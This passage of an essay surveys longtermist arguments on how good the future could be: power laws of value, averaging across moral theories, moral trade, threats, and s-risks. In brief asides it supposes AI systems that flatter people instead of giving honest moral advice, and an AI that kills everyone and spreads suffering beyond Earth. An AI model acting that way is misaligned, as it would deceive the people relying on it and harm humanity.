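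MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, whereas in August 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the gap was probably very large, pointing out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have heavy tails. But a heavy tail alone does not imply a thousandfold gap, because the size of the gap depends on how heavy the tail is and where it ends. It has to end somewhere, because a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation, and probably only so much experience.

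### From possible uses to likely ones

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argued for a large gap because the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to have essentially no value. MacAskill and Assadi now reject this step. Almost every way of arranging a tonne of metal, glass and rubber fails to produce a working car, but that doesn't mean a car factory will probably fail to produce one. People choose how to use resources and will never try most of the possible ways, so it matters which uses they are likely to choose.

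The "power laws of value" hypothesis avoids this mistake because it covers only things that people like and would want to create. Under this hypothesis, a few of those things are many orders of magnitude more valuable than all the rest, but people don't want them much more than the others. If so, the future might capture as little as 10⁻²⁰ of the value it could have had.

The Effective Altruism Forum user tylermjohn, who defends the hypothesis, expects our descendants to turn most stars into computers and then face choices that present-day values do little to settle. They will have to decide which computations count as conscious, and science may not reveal a clear boundary. Even people who agree on how much pleasure a computation contains may disagree about its worth. One person might value three units of pleasure three times as much as one unit, and another a hundred times as much. Each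 person's ideal future could then be nearly worthless by the other's standards.

This makes a very low score possible, but 10⁻²⁰ is hard to defend as an expected value. A one-in-a-million chance that people with the right values control 1% of all resources is enough to raise it to 10⁻⁸, a trillion times higher. When a reader pressed tylermjohn on this, he supposed a 1 in 30 chance that hedonists who know the facts agree on what is best, and that 1 in 20 members of the elite become such hedonists after reflection. Like-minded people would then control 1/600 of all resources on average, which gives an expected value of at least about 0.002 if they use their share well. He said he was making the numbers up, but the exercise made him a bit less pessimistic.

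The hypothesis also implies extreme gambles. He was asked whether he would give up a universe run by someone whose values he generally likes for a 0.1% chance that his own values decided everything and a 99.9% chance of extinction. He answered that he might have to value his own judgement nonillions of times more highly (a nonillion is 10³⁰). Anders Sandberg, who has studied how civilisations might spread between galaxies, questioned the assumption that anything short of the maximum is a disaster. He suggested that if values follow a power law and people keep discovering new ones, the best value found so far will keep rising. But that is a reason for hope only if people keep searching and act on what they find.

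### Averaging across theories

Few people are certain of any one theory of value, so an overall estimate of the loss has to combine several. But each theory has its own unit. Setting the best feasible future at 1 on every theory is only a convenient choice, like counting every country's highest banknote as 1 and then adding up the money.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's made-up example scored common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. The average of 0.53 assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. We could instead assume that a different gap is equal, such as one involving the worst feasible future. That future is worth −1 on the linear view and on the bounded view that has a floor as well as a ceiling, but −10,000 on the other bounded view, which has no floor. The table shows what the utopia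 is worth under each assumption, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

| Difference that is equally large on all three views | Value of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|
| From extinction to the best feasible future | 0.53 |
| From the worst to the best feasible future | 0.40 |
| From the worst feasible future to extinction | 0.40 |
| From extinction to common-sense utopia | 0.0003 |

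The loss from settling for the utopia is 47% with the first method and 99.97% with the last, even though the credences and the scores within each view are the same. The last method gives the utopia the same value under all three views, so the best feasible future is worth 10,000 times as much as the utopia under the linear view, and that view dominates the average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that fix the value of the best or worst feasible future, because those values depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. These methods imply that someone who learned this should have cut the weight they gave to linear views in ordinary decisions by a factor of more than a billion, which seems absurd.

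They find two other methods more plausible. One gives every view the same variance in value, given some probability distribution over outcomes. The other compares views in pairs. The linear view and the view without a floor seem to agree about how bad suffering is, and the two views with a ceiling seem to agree about how good happiness is. Together, these comparisons put all three views on one scale, where the best feasible future is 10,000 times better under the linear view than under the other two. The utopia is again worth about 0.0003 of the best future.

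The choice of method can also change which action is best. Suppose a cautious plan gives a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. If the gap between extinction and the best future is set equal on all views, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction, because the worst future is so bad on the view without a floor. With the pairwise method, the ambitious plan is about ten times better than the cautious one. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that with equal variance, the cautious plan is only slightly better.

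They tentatively conclude that linear views should dominate the average, at least when every option is better than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the best use of resources is ten times better than ordinary uses, and a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times better. If an ordinary use is worth the same on both hypotheses, the best use is on average about 1,000 times better, and almost all of that average comes from the less likely hypothesis. But a hypothesis on which the best use is ten billion times better would add far more to the average, unless it were correspondingly less likely, and nobody knows enough to be that confident it is false. The average grows without limit as more extreme hypotheses are added.

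If we instead fix the value of the best use at 1, ordinary uses are worth 0.1 on the first hypothesis and 0.0001 on the second. Their weighted average is 0.09, so the best use is only about 11 times better. More extreme hypotheses hardly change this. But because this method fixes the value of the best outcome, it has the problem with the size of the universe. Philosophers have no agreed way to choose between the methods, and some doubt that values on different theories can be compared at all. If they can't, we can still say that staying in the solar system loses 1% of the future's value on one theory and 99.99% on another, but we have no single severity to multiply by a probability.

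## Whether later generations would correct the mistakes

Even if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best feasible one, later generations might find that range and steer towards it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) to warn against a hasty reading of their earlier argument. They use flight as an example. Very few arrangements of metal make a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once.

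Most people might come to aim at the best future. If they don't, a minority with that aim might still get most of what it wants by trading with everyone else, or humanity might reach the best future without anyone aiming at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are most hopeful about trade, though they expect serious obstacles there too.

### Would most people come to agree?

Agreement would be enough to correct the mistakes only if most people with power reached an accurate view of what makes a future good and wanted to act on it. Alice, for example, may help the poor because she cares about them, and carry on even if she learns that something else would do more good. Or she may want to do whatever is best, and change course when she learns what that is. Philosophers call this second motive wanting the good *de dicto*. Without it, someone who starts with the wrong idea of a good future has little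 reason to look for a better one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that a surprising number of people expect this kind of agreement. Those people think even a world with a single ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future.

People already agree on a great deal, and many moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But much of the agreement is about things such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Like the agreement between theories of wellbeing, it may end once a civilisation has as much health and wealth as it can use.

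Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could end up much further apart than they are now. In a simple model that MacAskill describes, views start at the same point and wander at random, and the average gap between two views grows with the square root of time. Reflecting for 10,000 times as long makes the gap 100 times as wide. However, the model assumes that nothing pulls views towards the truth, and whether anything does is the main question. If good arguments pulled everyone towards the same place, and pulled harder on those further away, the gap would eventually stop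 growing.

The historical evidence is more hopeful. Attitudes to slavery, civil rights and women have improved over the last few centuries. The World Values Survey finds that as countries industrialise and then become knowledge economies, their people tend to become more secular and care more about self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

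But we learned our values from the society that this history produced, so we would probably see progress whichever way it had gone. The trend may also have causes that will not last. If liberal values spread because they suit economies that need educated workers, they could lose their advantage once AI does the work. The trend itself is also uncertain. MacAskill cites a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev that finds a growing gap over the last 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world on subjects such as divorce and homosexuality, though he and Moorhouse have not vetted the study.

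By some standards, the world has become worse. If American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late 19th century, the United States would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian may therefore count smaller families as an enormous loss. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 but now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

Much past progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do this, nor can people who will never exist because a civilisation chose too small a population. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain.

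OscarD, a reader who commented on the summary, found all this a little too pessimistic. People who are richer and happier, and who suffered less as children, may have more time and capacity to think about ethics, so prosperity could bring some moral progress. A minority who seek the truth could also gradually persuade the rest over many generations. Moorhouse replied that the very rich still have other things to do with their free time, and that false ideas may spread better than true ones. OscarD answered that the minority's efforts would still help if true and false ideas spread equally well, and would fail only if true ideas spread worse. This is a good answer if the minority has unlimited time, but lock-in could end the process early.

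### Reflection with the help of AI

Moral philosophy may be too hard for us. Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs that can barely walk on their hind legs. Superintelligent AI could do better by settling factual disputes, pointing out errors in reasoning and raising considerations no human would have thought of. Forethought's essay describes a scenario in which each person runs billions of simulations of themselves, each of which reflects for millions of years from a different starting point.

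People would still have to want to find their mistakes and act on what they learned. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Someone devoted to a religion or to the environment might ask AI only for conclusions that fit their beliefs. Others would refuse to act on the conclusions they would reach after longer reflection. For example, after a million years of thought you might conclude that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

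The AI could try to explain the reasoning, but an argument that would persuade you after a million years may not persuade you now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

### The case against expecting convergence

They split their main argument into two cases: either there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, as moral realists believe, or there are none, as antirealists believe.

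If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for people to converge on, but a society that could discover them might still not act on them. The facts need not resemble anything we now want, so the correct view might strike most people as alien. On some theories, believing that an act is wrong automatically gives you a motive to avoid it. People might then refuse to listen to moral arguments, as many of us avoid lectures about how much we should give to charity. On other theories, you can believe that you ought to give and feel no inclination to do so.

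If antirealism is true, morality is closer to what people already want, but people want different things. The best future by a person's standards might be the one they would choose after ideal reflection, and different people would probably choose different futures. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and wanted only to maximise pleasure, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how much to give a simple theory. If near-best futures are rare, a small difference on any of these questions could eliminate most of the value.

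Some commenters replied that, after reflection, they would still want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's goals closer together. MacAskill thinks the commenters' confidence may be like that of a six-year-old who is sure a classmate will be their best friend forever.

The antirealist half of the argument is stronger, at least for people whose values are as demanding as it assumes. The realist half relies on guesses about how strange the moral truth would be and how people would respond to it. People have sometimes made large sacrifices to act on their moral conclusions. Britain, for example, spent money and lost sailors for decades to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. But that took a small share of the country's income, whereas the correct moral view might require nearly all the resources within reach.

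The argument also challenges a common reason for preferring human control to AI control. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to agree with each other far more than with AI systems, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that shared human nature is much too weak to lead people to the same tiny target. If anything could do that, it would be a feature of the world itself, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and this might persuade aliens and AI systems too.

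Forethought's essay gives an illustrative calculation against the view that, if nobody's views would converge, each of us should seek as much power as possible. Someone with a billionth of the world's power might expect a future worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if they controlled everything. Multiplying their power by a hundred would raise that to a millionth. If humans, aliens and AI systems would instead broadly converge, the future might be worth 0.1 if humanity survived. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.001% would then gain as much as the hundredfold increase in power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a life's work could achieve more than that. The comparison assumes that the best future is equally valuable in both cases.

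### Moral trade

A minority with the right values might not need to convince anyone, because it could trade for what it wants. A multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them from collectors who would rather have the money, despite owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. People can trade for moral reasons too. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, he can start recycling if she stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

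Suppose that 99% of people want the Milky Way to become a common-sense utopia and don't mind what happens elsewhere, as long as it isn't terrible. The other 1% are total utilitarians, who value all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. If the two groups split every galaxy 99 to 1, the majority would get 99% of what it wants and the utilitarians 1%. If the majority instead took the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians took everything else, both groups would get practically 100%.

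Groups could also trade because some want resources sooner than others, or because some are more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Superintelligent AI could find these trades with almost no effort and write contracts that nobody could break.

Now suppose the majority wants monuments to itself in every galaxy. Both groups want the same resources, and a galaxy that one group uses is lost to the other. The majority gets 0.99 of what it wants, the utilitarians get 0.01, and swapping galaxies doesn't change either share.

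They could still gain from something that serves both purposes. For example, each group might consider a monument that also houses happy minds 90% as good as its own favourite use of resources. The utilitarians could then agree to build these on their 1% of resources if the majority builds them on another 9%. The majority would still score 0.99, with 0.90 from its ordinary monuments and 0.09 from the shared ones. The trade would raise the utilitarians' score ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09, but they would still miss 91% of the value.

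These figures are invented, and 90% is optimistic. If each group's ideal use of resources is very specific, a mixture of the two may be nearly worthless to both. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can offer each other less than either could offer an environmentalist.

Much therefore depends on how many groups want ever more resources. Few people now have goals on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually altruistic. But great wealth and long reflection could give many other people such goals. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with such goals as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, then about one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies would be, and not all of these altruists would have the right values.

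Timing also matters, because people who would happily give up distant galaxies today in return for security and comfort may refuse once they have both and start wanting galaxies for other purposes.

### Threats and concentrated power

The power to make binding commitments also makes threats more effective. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She can commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless he hands over half his galaxies. If he agrees, he can do only half of what he could have done, and no animal is better off than if Alice had never existed. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the harm could outweigh everything the two of them gained by trading.

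People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. Laws against blackmail exist, but it may be hard to draft one that stops all such threats and that every group would accept. Little public research exists on the problem, partly because spreading knowledge of it could make threats more likely. Forethought's essay concludes that if people could prevent threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of view it considers except linear ones.

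Trade also works only if someone with the right values has something to trade. A majority could forbid whatever the minority most wants, and a small group of rulers might include nobody with the right values. But OscarD pointed out that a small group drawn at random is also more likely than a large one to contain an unusually large share of such people, so on average they hold the same share of power in either case.

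Concentrating power is still worse if a little power can achieve a lot. Suppose that 1% of people have the right values, and that trade would turn their 1% of power into a future worth 0.5. If a single ruler were chosen at random instead, and rulers with other values created nothing of value, there would be a 1% chance of a future worth 1 and a 99% chance of one worth 0, giving an expected value of 0.01. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had intended. Moorhouse added, as a complication, that theories on which a little power can achieve a lot of good tend to be more sensitive to bad things, and that a world with more independent groups may contain more that would produce those bad things.

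In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to about 10% because of the arguments about partial agreement and trade, then settled on a best guess of 5–10% after closer study. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a figure comfortably above 1% leaves aside the risk of astronomical suffering, so anyone who takes that risk seriously should expect a lower figure.

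### If nobody aims at the good

People have become far richer over the last few centuries, although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world. Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker feed us out of self-interest. Perhaps people who want good lives for themselves will produce a near-best future in the same way.

Self-interest could lead later generations to correct the mistakes if the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it, and if having a wonderful experience tends to convince people that it is good. Everyone would then seek out the same excellent experiences. But the best experiences might be possible only for minds so different from ours that we could not have them and remain ourselves. People acting out of self-interest would also have no reason to create happy strangers, and may have a reason to create servants who are unhappy.

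Some valuable things are useful for almost any goal, so a civilisation that wants only power will still acquire knowledge and build impressive machines. But it will probably produce less of them than a civilisation that values them for their own sake, just as someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants as many as possible. Things pursued only because they are useful are therefore unlikely to make a future mostly great.

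### The argument from satisfied selfish wants

A more promising idea is that wealth itself will make people aim at the good. Economists can represent a person's preferences as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what the person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while g rises in roughly a straight line. A tenth house adds little to a comfortable life, but saving a tenth child matters as much as saving the first.

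Suppose a person's utility is U = ln x + y/1,000,000, where x is the dollars they spend on themselves and y is the dollars they spend on moral aims. They spend the first million dollars on themselves, because until then another dollar of x adds more utility than another dollar of y. Every later dollar goes to moral aims, so with a billion dollars they spend 99.9% on them. If they cared a thousand times less about morality, they would spend the first billion on themselves, but with a trillion they would still spend 99.9% on moral aims. In a civilisation millions of times richer than ours, even a faint wish to do good could determine how people use most of the galaxies.

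However, some selfish wants may never level off, such as a dictator's wish to own ever more star systems or, in another example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, the wish to live as long as possible. Suppose the person in the formula above also gets twice as much satisfaction from a dollar spent on collecting galaxies as from a dollar spent on moral aims. Every dollar after the first half million then goes to galaxies, and moral aims get nothing, however rich the person becomes. Rivalry can have a similar effect. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they succeed, but if many people want this, none can safely stop.

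The moral aims could also be mistaken, like those of the dictator who fills the universe with temples to his god.

Giving by today's billionaires provides limited support for the argument. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that. But they reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill estimates that giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. The share of spending is the better test because the theory is about spending, but it is still far below nearly 100%. The money they reinvest may or may not go to charity later.

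Patience might also favour altruists. People who care about future generations as much as their own have more reason to save, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. But patient people can also be selfish or fanatical, and the most important decisions may be made before the savings have grown much.

### Bostrom's wide basin of attraction

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. They compare this effect to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets the others escape. If this is right, a decent civilisation's moral mistakes would mostly be temporary.

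One objection to expecting later generations to correct the mistakes is that many outcomes could be stable and only some of them good, since a permanent dictator could keep almost any kind of society in place. People who foresaw that moral arguments would change their minds could bind themselves in advance to use their resources as they now intend. Evolution could also push civilisations towards a single form, but that form need not be good.

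It is also possible that only some groups would enter the basin. If groups with 30% of all resources achieved 90% of the value possible with their share, and everyone else achieved nothing, the future would be worth 0.27. Bostrom's idea therefore works only if groups that keep improving hold nearly all resources, which is much less plausible than some groups continuing to improve.

### Time to reflect

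People can correct their mistakes only before they make decisions they cannot reverse. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection" on what is worth doing, to begin once humanity is safe. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that has not chosen a final destination but is well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

More time would not by itself make people want the right things, and if antirealism is true, their views might move further apart the longer they thought. This is a reason to agree on how to share resources before people start reflecting. They have an interest in terms that are fair to every view until they know which view they will hold, after which they will bargain for their own.

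In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader wanted an international pause in AI development now, partly so that people could work out how to make AI systems better at moral philosophy before relying on their advice. Another participant tentatively replied that a pause in two years might be ten times as useful, because AI could by then help with the work. The tenfold figure is a guess, and waiting makes sense only if a pause is still possible then and AI systems give honest moral advice instead of telling people what they want to hear.

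## Futures worse than extinction

A future could contain so much more suffering than happiness that extinction would be better. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, such a future has a negative value. A future worth −1 has a severity of 2, twice that of extinction, which destroys all the achievable value.

Most research on such futures concerns s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) defines them as risks of events that would cause cosmically significant amounts of suffering, where significance is relative to expected future suffering. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires the suffering to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude, which excludes present-day factory farming. An s-risk need not make the future negative overall. For example, a galaxy full of misery would count even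 if happy people filled a billion other galaxies.

### What a small chance does to the expected value

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a probability q of a hellish future worth −B, and that all other futures are worth G on average. The expected value of survival is

(1 − q) × G − q × B

which falls to zero when q = G/(G + B). The table shows this break-even probability for several invented values.

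| Value of the hellish future | Break-even chance if other futures average 0.1 | If they average 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 33% |
| −4 | 2.4% | 11% |
| −10 | 1% | 5% |
| −10,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% |

The 0.1 used for G is the top of MacAskill's best guess of 5–10%, and he and Moorhouse leave astronomical suffering aside in arguing for their estimate. If G is 0.1, B is 10 and the hellish future has a 2% chance, survival has an expected value of about −0.1, so preventing extinction would do harm. Cutting that chance to 1% would raise the expected value by 0.101, slightly more than the gain from doubling the value of all the other futures.

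A future can have negative value even if only a small part of it is hellish. On a linear view that weights suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, a civilisation that puts 10% of its resources to the best possible use and 1% to the worst has zero net value.

### How it could happen

Baumann's first category is "incidental" suffering, an unwanted side effect of getting something people do want. For example, farmers cage hens to produce eggs cheaply. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so software might learn faster from penalties and rewards than from rewards alone, and if it were complex enough it might suffer. An advanced AI system might run huge numbers of simulated minds to study human psychology or predict what a rival will do, and those minds might suffer too. People have paid to watch gladiators and public executions, and some might pay to watch simulated victims who really feel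 what happens to them.

Settlers who make other planets habitable could also spread wild animals there. Many wild animals starve, fall ill or get eaten, often very young, so spreading them across a galaxy could create an immense amount of suffering. Baumann calls suffering that arises without any powerful agent a "natural" s-risk and worries about it least. Nobody has observed life elsewhere, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

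His remaining category, "agential" s-risks, covers suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. He hopes that sadism will be rare and that laws will restrain it, but technology could greatly increase the harm one sadist can do, especially one who rules a country. People with power over many digital minds could also threaten to torture them. Someone making a threat has a reason to choose whatever the target hates most, so carrying out a threat against altruists might come closer to the worst possible outcome than ordinary cruelty would.

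Moral error makes incidental suffering more likely. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that babies felt pain as older people do. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) mentions the worry that we will mistreat digital minds as we mistreat animals, since we might also regard them mainly as tools. Software cannot flinch when hurt, and its owner could train it to deny having feelings. Protecting software that feels nothing could waste resources but would not hurt anyone directly.

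Baumann gives no probabilities for these scenarios. He calls them informed guesses for illustration, and thinks that together they could make up only a small fraction of s-risks, because the worst dangers may be ones that nobody has imagined. His earlier *S-risk FAQ* (2017) suggests only that the probability may not be negligible. *Beyond Existential Risk* expects some future actors to try to maximise the good and a much smaller but nonzero number to try to maximise the bad. These judgements rest on human history and plausible mechanisms, which can show that an outcome is possible but can hardly distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. The table shows that this difference could decide whether survival is good in expectation.

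### Whether badness has a limit

MacAskill and Assadi argue that there is no limit to how bad the world can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be. They imagine "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can let this happen or use a technology that will either make the hell ten times as populous or painlessly end civilisation before the hell begins.

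If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the decision-maker should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this fairly plausible (their article accidentally applies the 10% to the painless ending). Now suppose badness levels off as the number of victims grows, and the smaller hell is already 99% of the way to the worst possible value. On the curve W/(W + h), where W is now the number of terrible lives, the larger hell is 99.9% of the way there. This implies that the decision-maker should accept a 99% chance of ten times as many victims in return for a 1% chance of the painless ending, which is very hard to believe.

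Moorhouse and MacAskill give another argument against a floor. If a view scores good and bad things separately, and the world is already close to the floor, then on that view any amount of further suffering would be worth adding to gain a little happiness.

If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, human survival can look terrible. Suppose that a common-sense utopia in one solar system is already close to the upper limit. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems, and somebody could use them all to produce suffering. This worst case would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the upper limit is above it. Anyone who thinks its probability is greater than one in 10²² must conclude that human survival is bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi, who don't recommend extinction, argue that an upper limit on value is therefore a poor defence of Maxipok, since it could imply that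 promoting extinction is among the best things to do.

The argument works only if the value of the best future has a low ceiling. On a linear view, that value also grows with the number of stars, so the factor of 10²² cancels out. But raising the ceiling a little barely weakens the argument. If it took a million utopian solar systems to get close to the ceiling, a chance of one in 10¹⁶ would still be enough for the argument to hold.

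The argument also depends on badness growing quickly with size, which is a stronger assumption than badness having no limit. If badness grew with the square root of the number of star systems, 10²² hells would be 10¹¹ times as bad as one, and the break-even chance would be one in 100 billion. If each doubling of the number added only as much badness as the first hell, 10²² hells would be about 74 times as bad as one, and the break-even chance would be above 1%, even though badness had no limit. Our intuitions about multiplying a hell by ten give some support to proportional growth, but they may be little guide to multiplying it by 10²².

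Nobody can estimate a probability as small as one in 10²², and people often adopt a ceiling to keep minute chances of enormous stakes from dominating every decision, so they could ignore such chances here too. But the argument doesn't depend on the very worst case. If one star system in a million became a hell, there would be 10¹⁶ of them. If the harm grows in proportion to their number, even a one-in-a-billion chance of this would carry an expected loss ten million times as large as anything the best possible future could add.

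Finally, extinction is better than a future of suffering only if it prevents that suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if humanity does not settle this part of the universe, aliens might, and they might be more likely than us to create a hell. An AI system that killed everyone could also go on to cause suffering beyond Earth.

People who accept both the low ceiling and proportional growth in badness therefore have few ways to avoid the conclusion. That conclusion seems to be better evidence against combining the two views than in favour of extinction. Even someone who thought extinction would be the better outcome could consistently think it monstrous to bring it about. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023), Magnus Vinding argues that altruists should cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs, and nearly all of those people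 want humanity to survive.

### How much suffering counts

Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) defends views, often with Buddhist or Epicurean roots, on which nothing has positive value on its own. Friendship and knowledge are valuable only through their relation to something else, such as the suffering they prevent. On these views no future is better than an empty one, so the best feasible future cannot be worth more than extinction and the scale from 0 to 1 cannot be used.

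Other views reach similar conclusions without denying that happiness is good. The philosopher Joseph Mendola, quoted in the Center's reply to Toby Ord's criticism of negative utilitarianism, would judge actions by the worst moment of experience anyone has and try to improve that moment first. On such a view, one second of the worst agony outweighs any number of galaxies full of happy beings. Knutsson and Vinding describe how someone may also come to give priority to suffering indirectly, by believing that adding beings never makes the world better or that wellbeing is just the absence of bad things.

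Many people also accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good in itself. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill objects that any argument that creating a miserable life is bad would also support the claim that creating a happy one is good. The *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* replies that this objection is far too strong. For example, a miserable person has a complaint about existing, while someone who never exists has no complaint about missing a happy life. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the happy life has no value.

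In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks us to imagine being offered a hundred dollars on condition that someone endures an hour of the worst possible torture. Few people would defend taking the money. But refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent the same torture leads to practically the same outcome, in which one person keeps the money and another is tortured. This is a powerful argument for giving up small pleasures to prevent agony. It doesn't show that agony outweighs even the largest amount of happiness, because a hundred dollars buys very little happiness.

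Classical utilitarians give equally intense happiness and suffering equal weight, while others give suffering more. Part of this disagreement is about how to measure intensity. One person may say that agony counts a hundred times as much as an equally intense joy, and another that the agony is a hundred times as intense as the joy, but both would require the same number of good days to make up for a day of torture. If evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best joys, weights based on our own experience could be wrong for minds that engineers design. This possibility doesn't affect the view that one person's joy can never compensate for another's torture, however intense the joy.

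In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness once we allow for uncertainty about which moral view is right. If the worst use of resources produces as much suffering as the best use produces happiness, the worst future would then be worth between −4 and −10. He still suspects that achieving better futures is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he notes that many people who focus on s-risks have come to doubt that they know how to reduce them.

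### Is the future's expected value positive?

Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking that humanity's survival would be good, but at the end of the last book he published in his lifetime, he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen contrasts him with David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life, and with Todd May, who thinks our treatment of animals makes the case for extinction worth taking seriously.

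Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider adding up the welfare of all beings alive today and projecting it forward. The problem is that animals vastly outnumber people, so the result depends on how much animals' experiences count and whether insects have any. The projection also assumes that a spacefaring civilisation would resemble today's Earth, with its farms and forests.

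A better argument is based on what future people will want. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* holds that the extreme outcomes mostly determine the expected value, and that future people are more likely to try to maximise good than to maximise bad. Suppose that people maximising good control everything in 1% of futures, and people maximising bad control everything in 0.01%. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10, these two possibilities together add 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009 to the expected value.

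But people who try to maximise the good may be wrong about what is good. If they achieve only 1% of what they could, the total falls to about −0.001. Sadists might miss the worst possible use of resources just as easily, which would make the total positive again. The argument also leaves out incidental suffering, which can occur without anyone wanting it. Optimists can reply that better technology should make such suffering easier to avoid, as meat grown without animals might do for farming. Baumann would reply that some people who would prefer to avoid suffering still won't make even a small sacrifice to do so.

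A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's article, doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living. The reader argued that if a life is bad when the person would rather die, and future people can end their lives, few bad lives would last. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists, but there are other important exceptions. A caged hen cannot choose to die, and the owner of a digital mind could prevent it from switching itself off or restore it from a copy.

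Some people argue that survival preserves a choice, because later generations will know more and could still choose extinction if the future looked bad. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* argues that this option is worth little. It helps only if the people in charge would use it for moral reasons, and people wise and caring enough to do so would probably have made a good future anyway. In the worst futures, the people with the power to end the suffering are the ones who cause it or don't care about it.

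Humanity's survival could also reduce suffering. If humanity dies out and nature remains, wild animals will go on suffering for hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps only humans could ever help them. Even someone who cares only about suffering therefore has to weigh how much of it people might prevent against how much they might spread.

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* collects many arguments on both sides and notes that, even if the future's expected value is positive, a lower value makes preventing extinction less important compared with improving the future. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, adds that measures against one danger can increase another. A plan that saves humanity by giving one government total control might also give a future sadist control of everything. If suffering and happiness count equally, the case for a positive value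 is fairly good, because far more people want happiness than want misery. If suffering counts ten times as much, the answer depends on whether the chance of a hellish future is nearer 0.1% or 5%, and nobody has good evidence about that.

### Which s-risks are existential catastrophes

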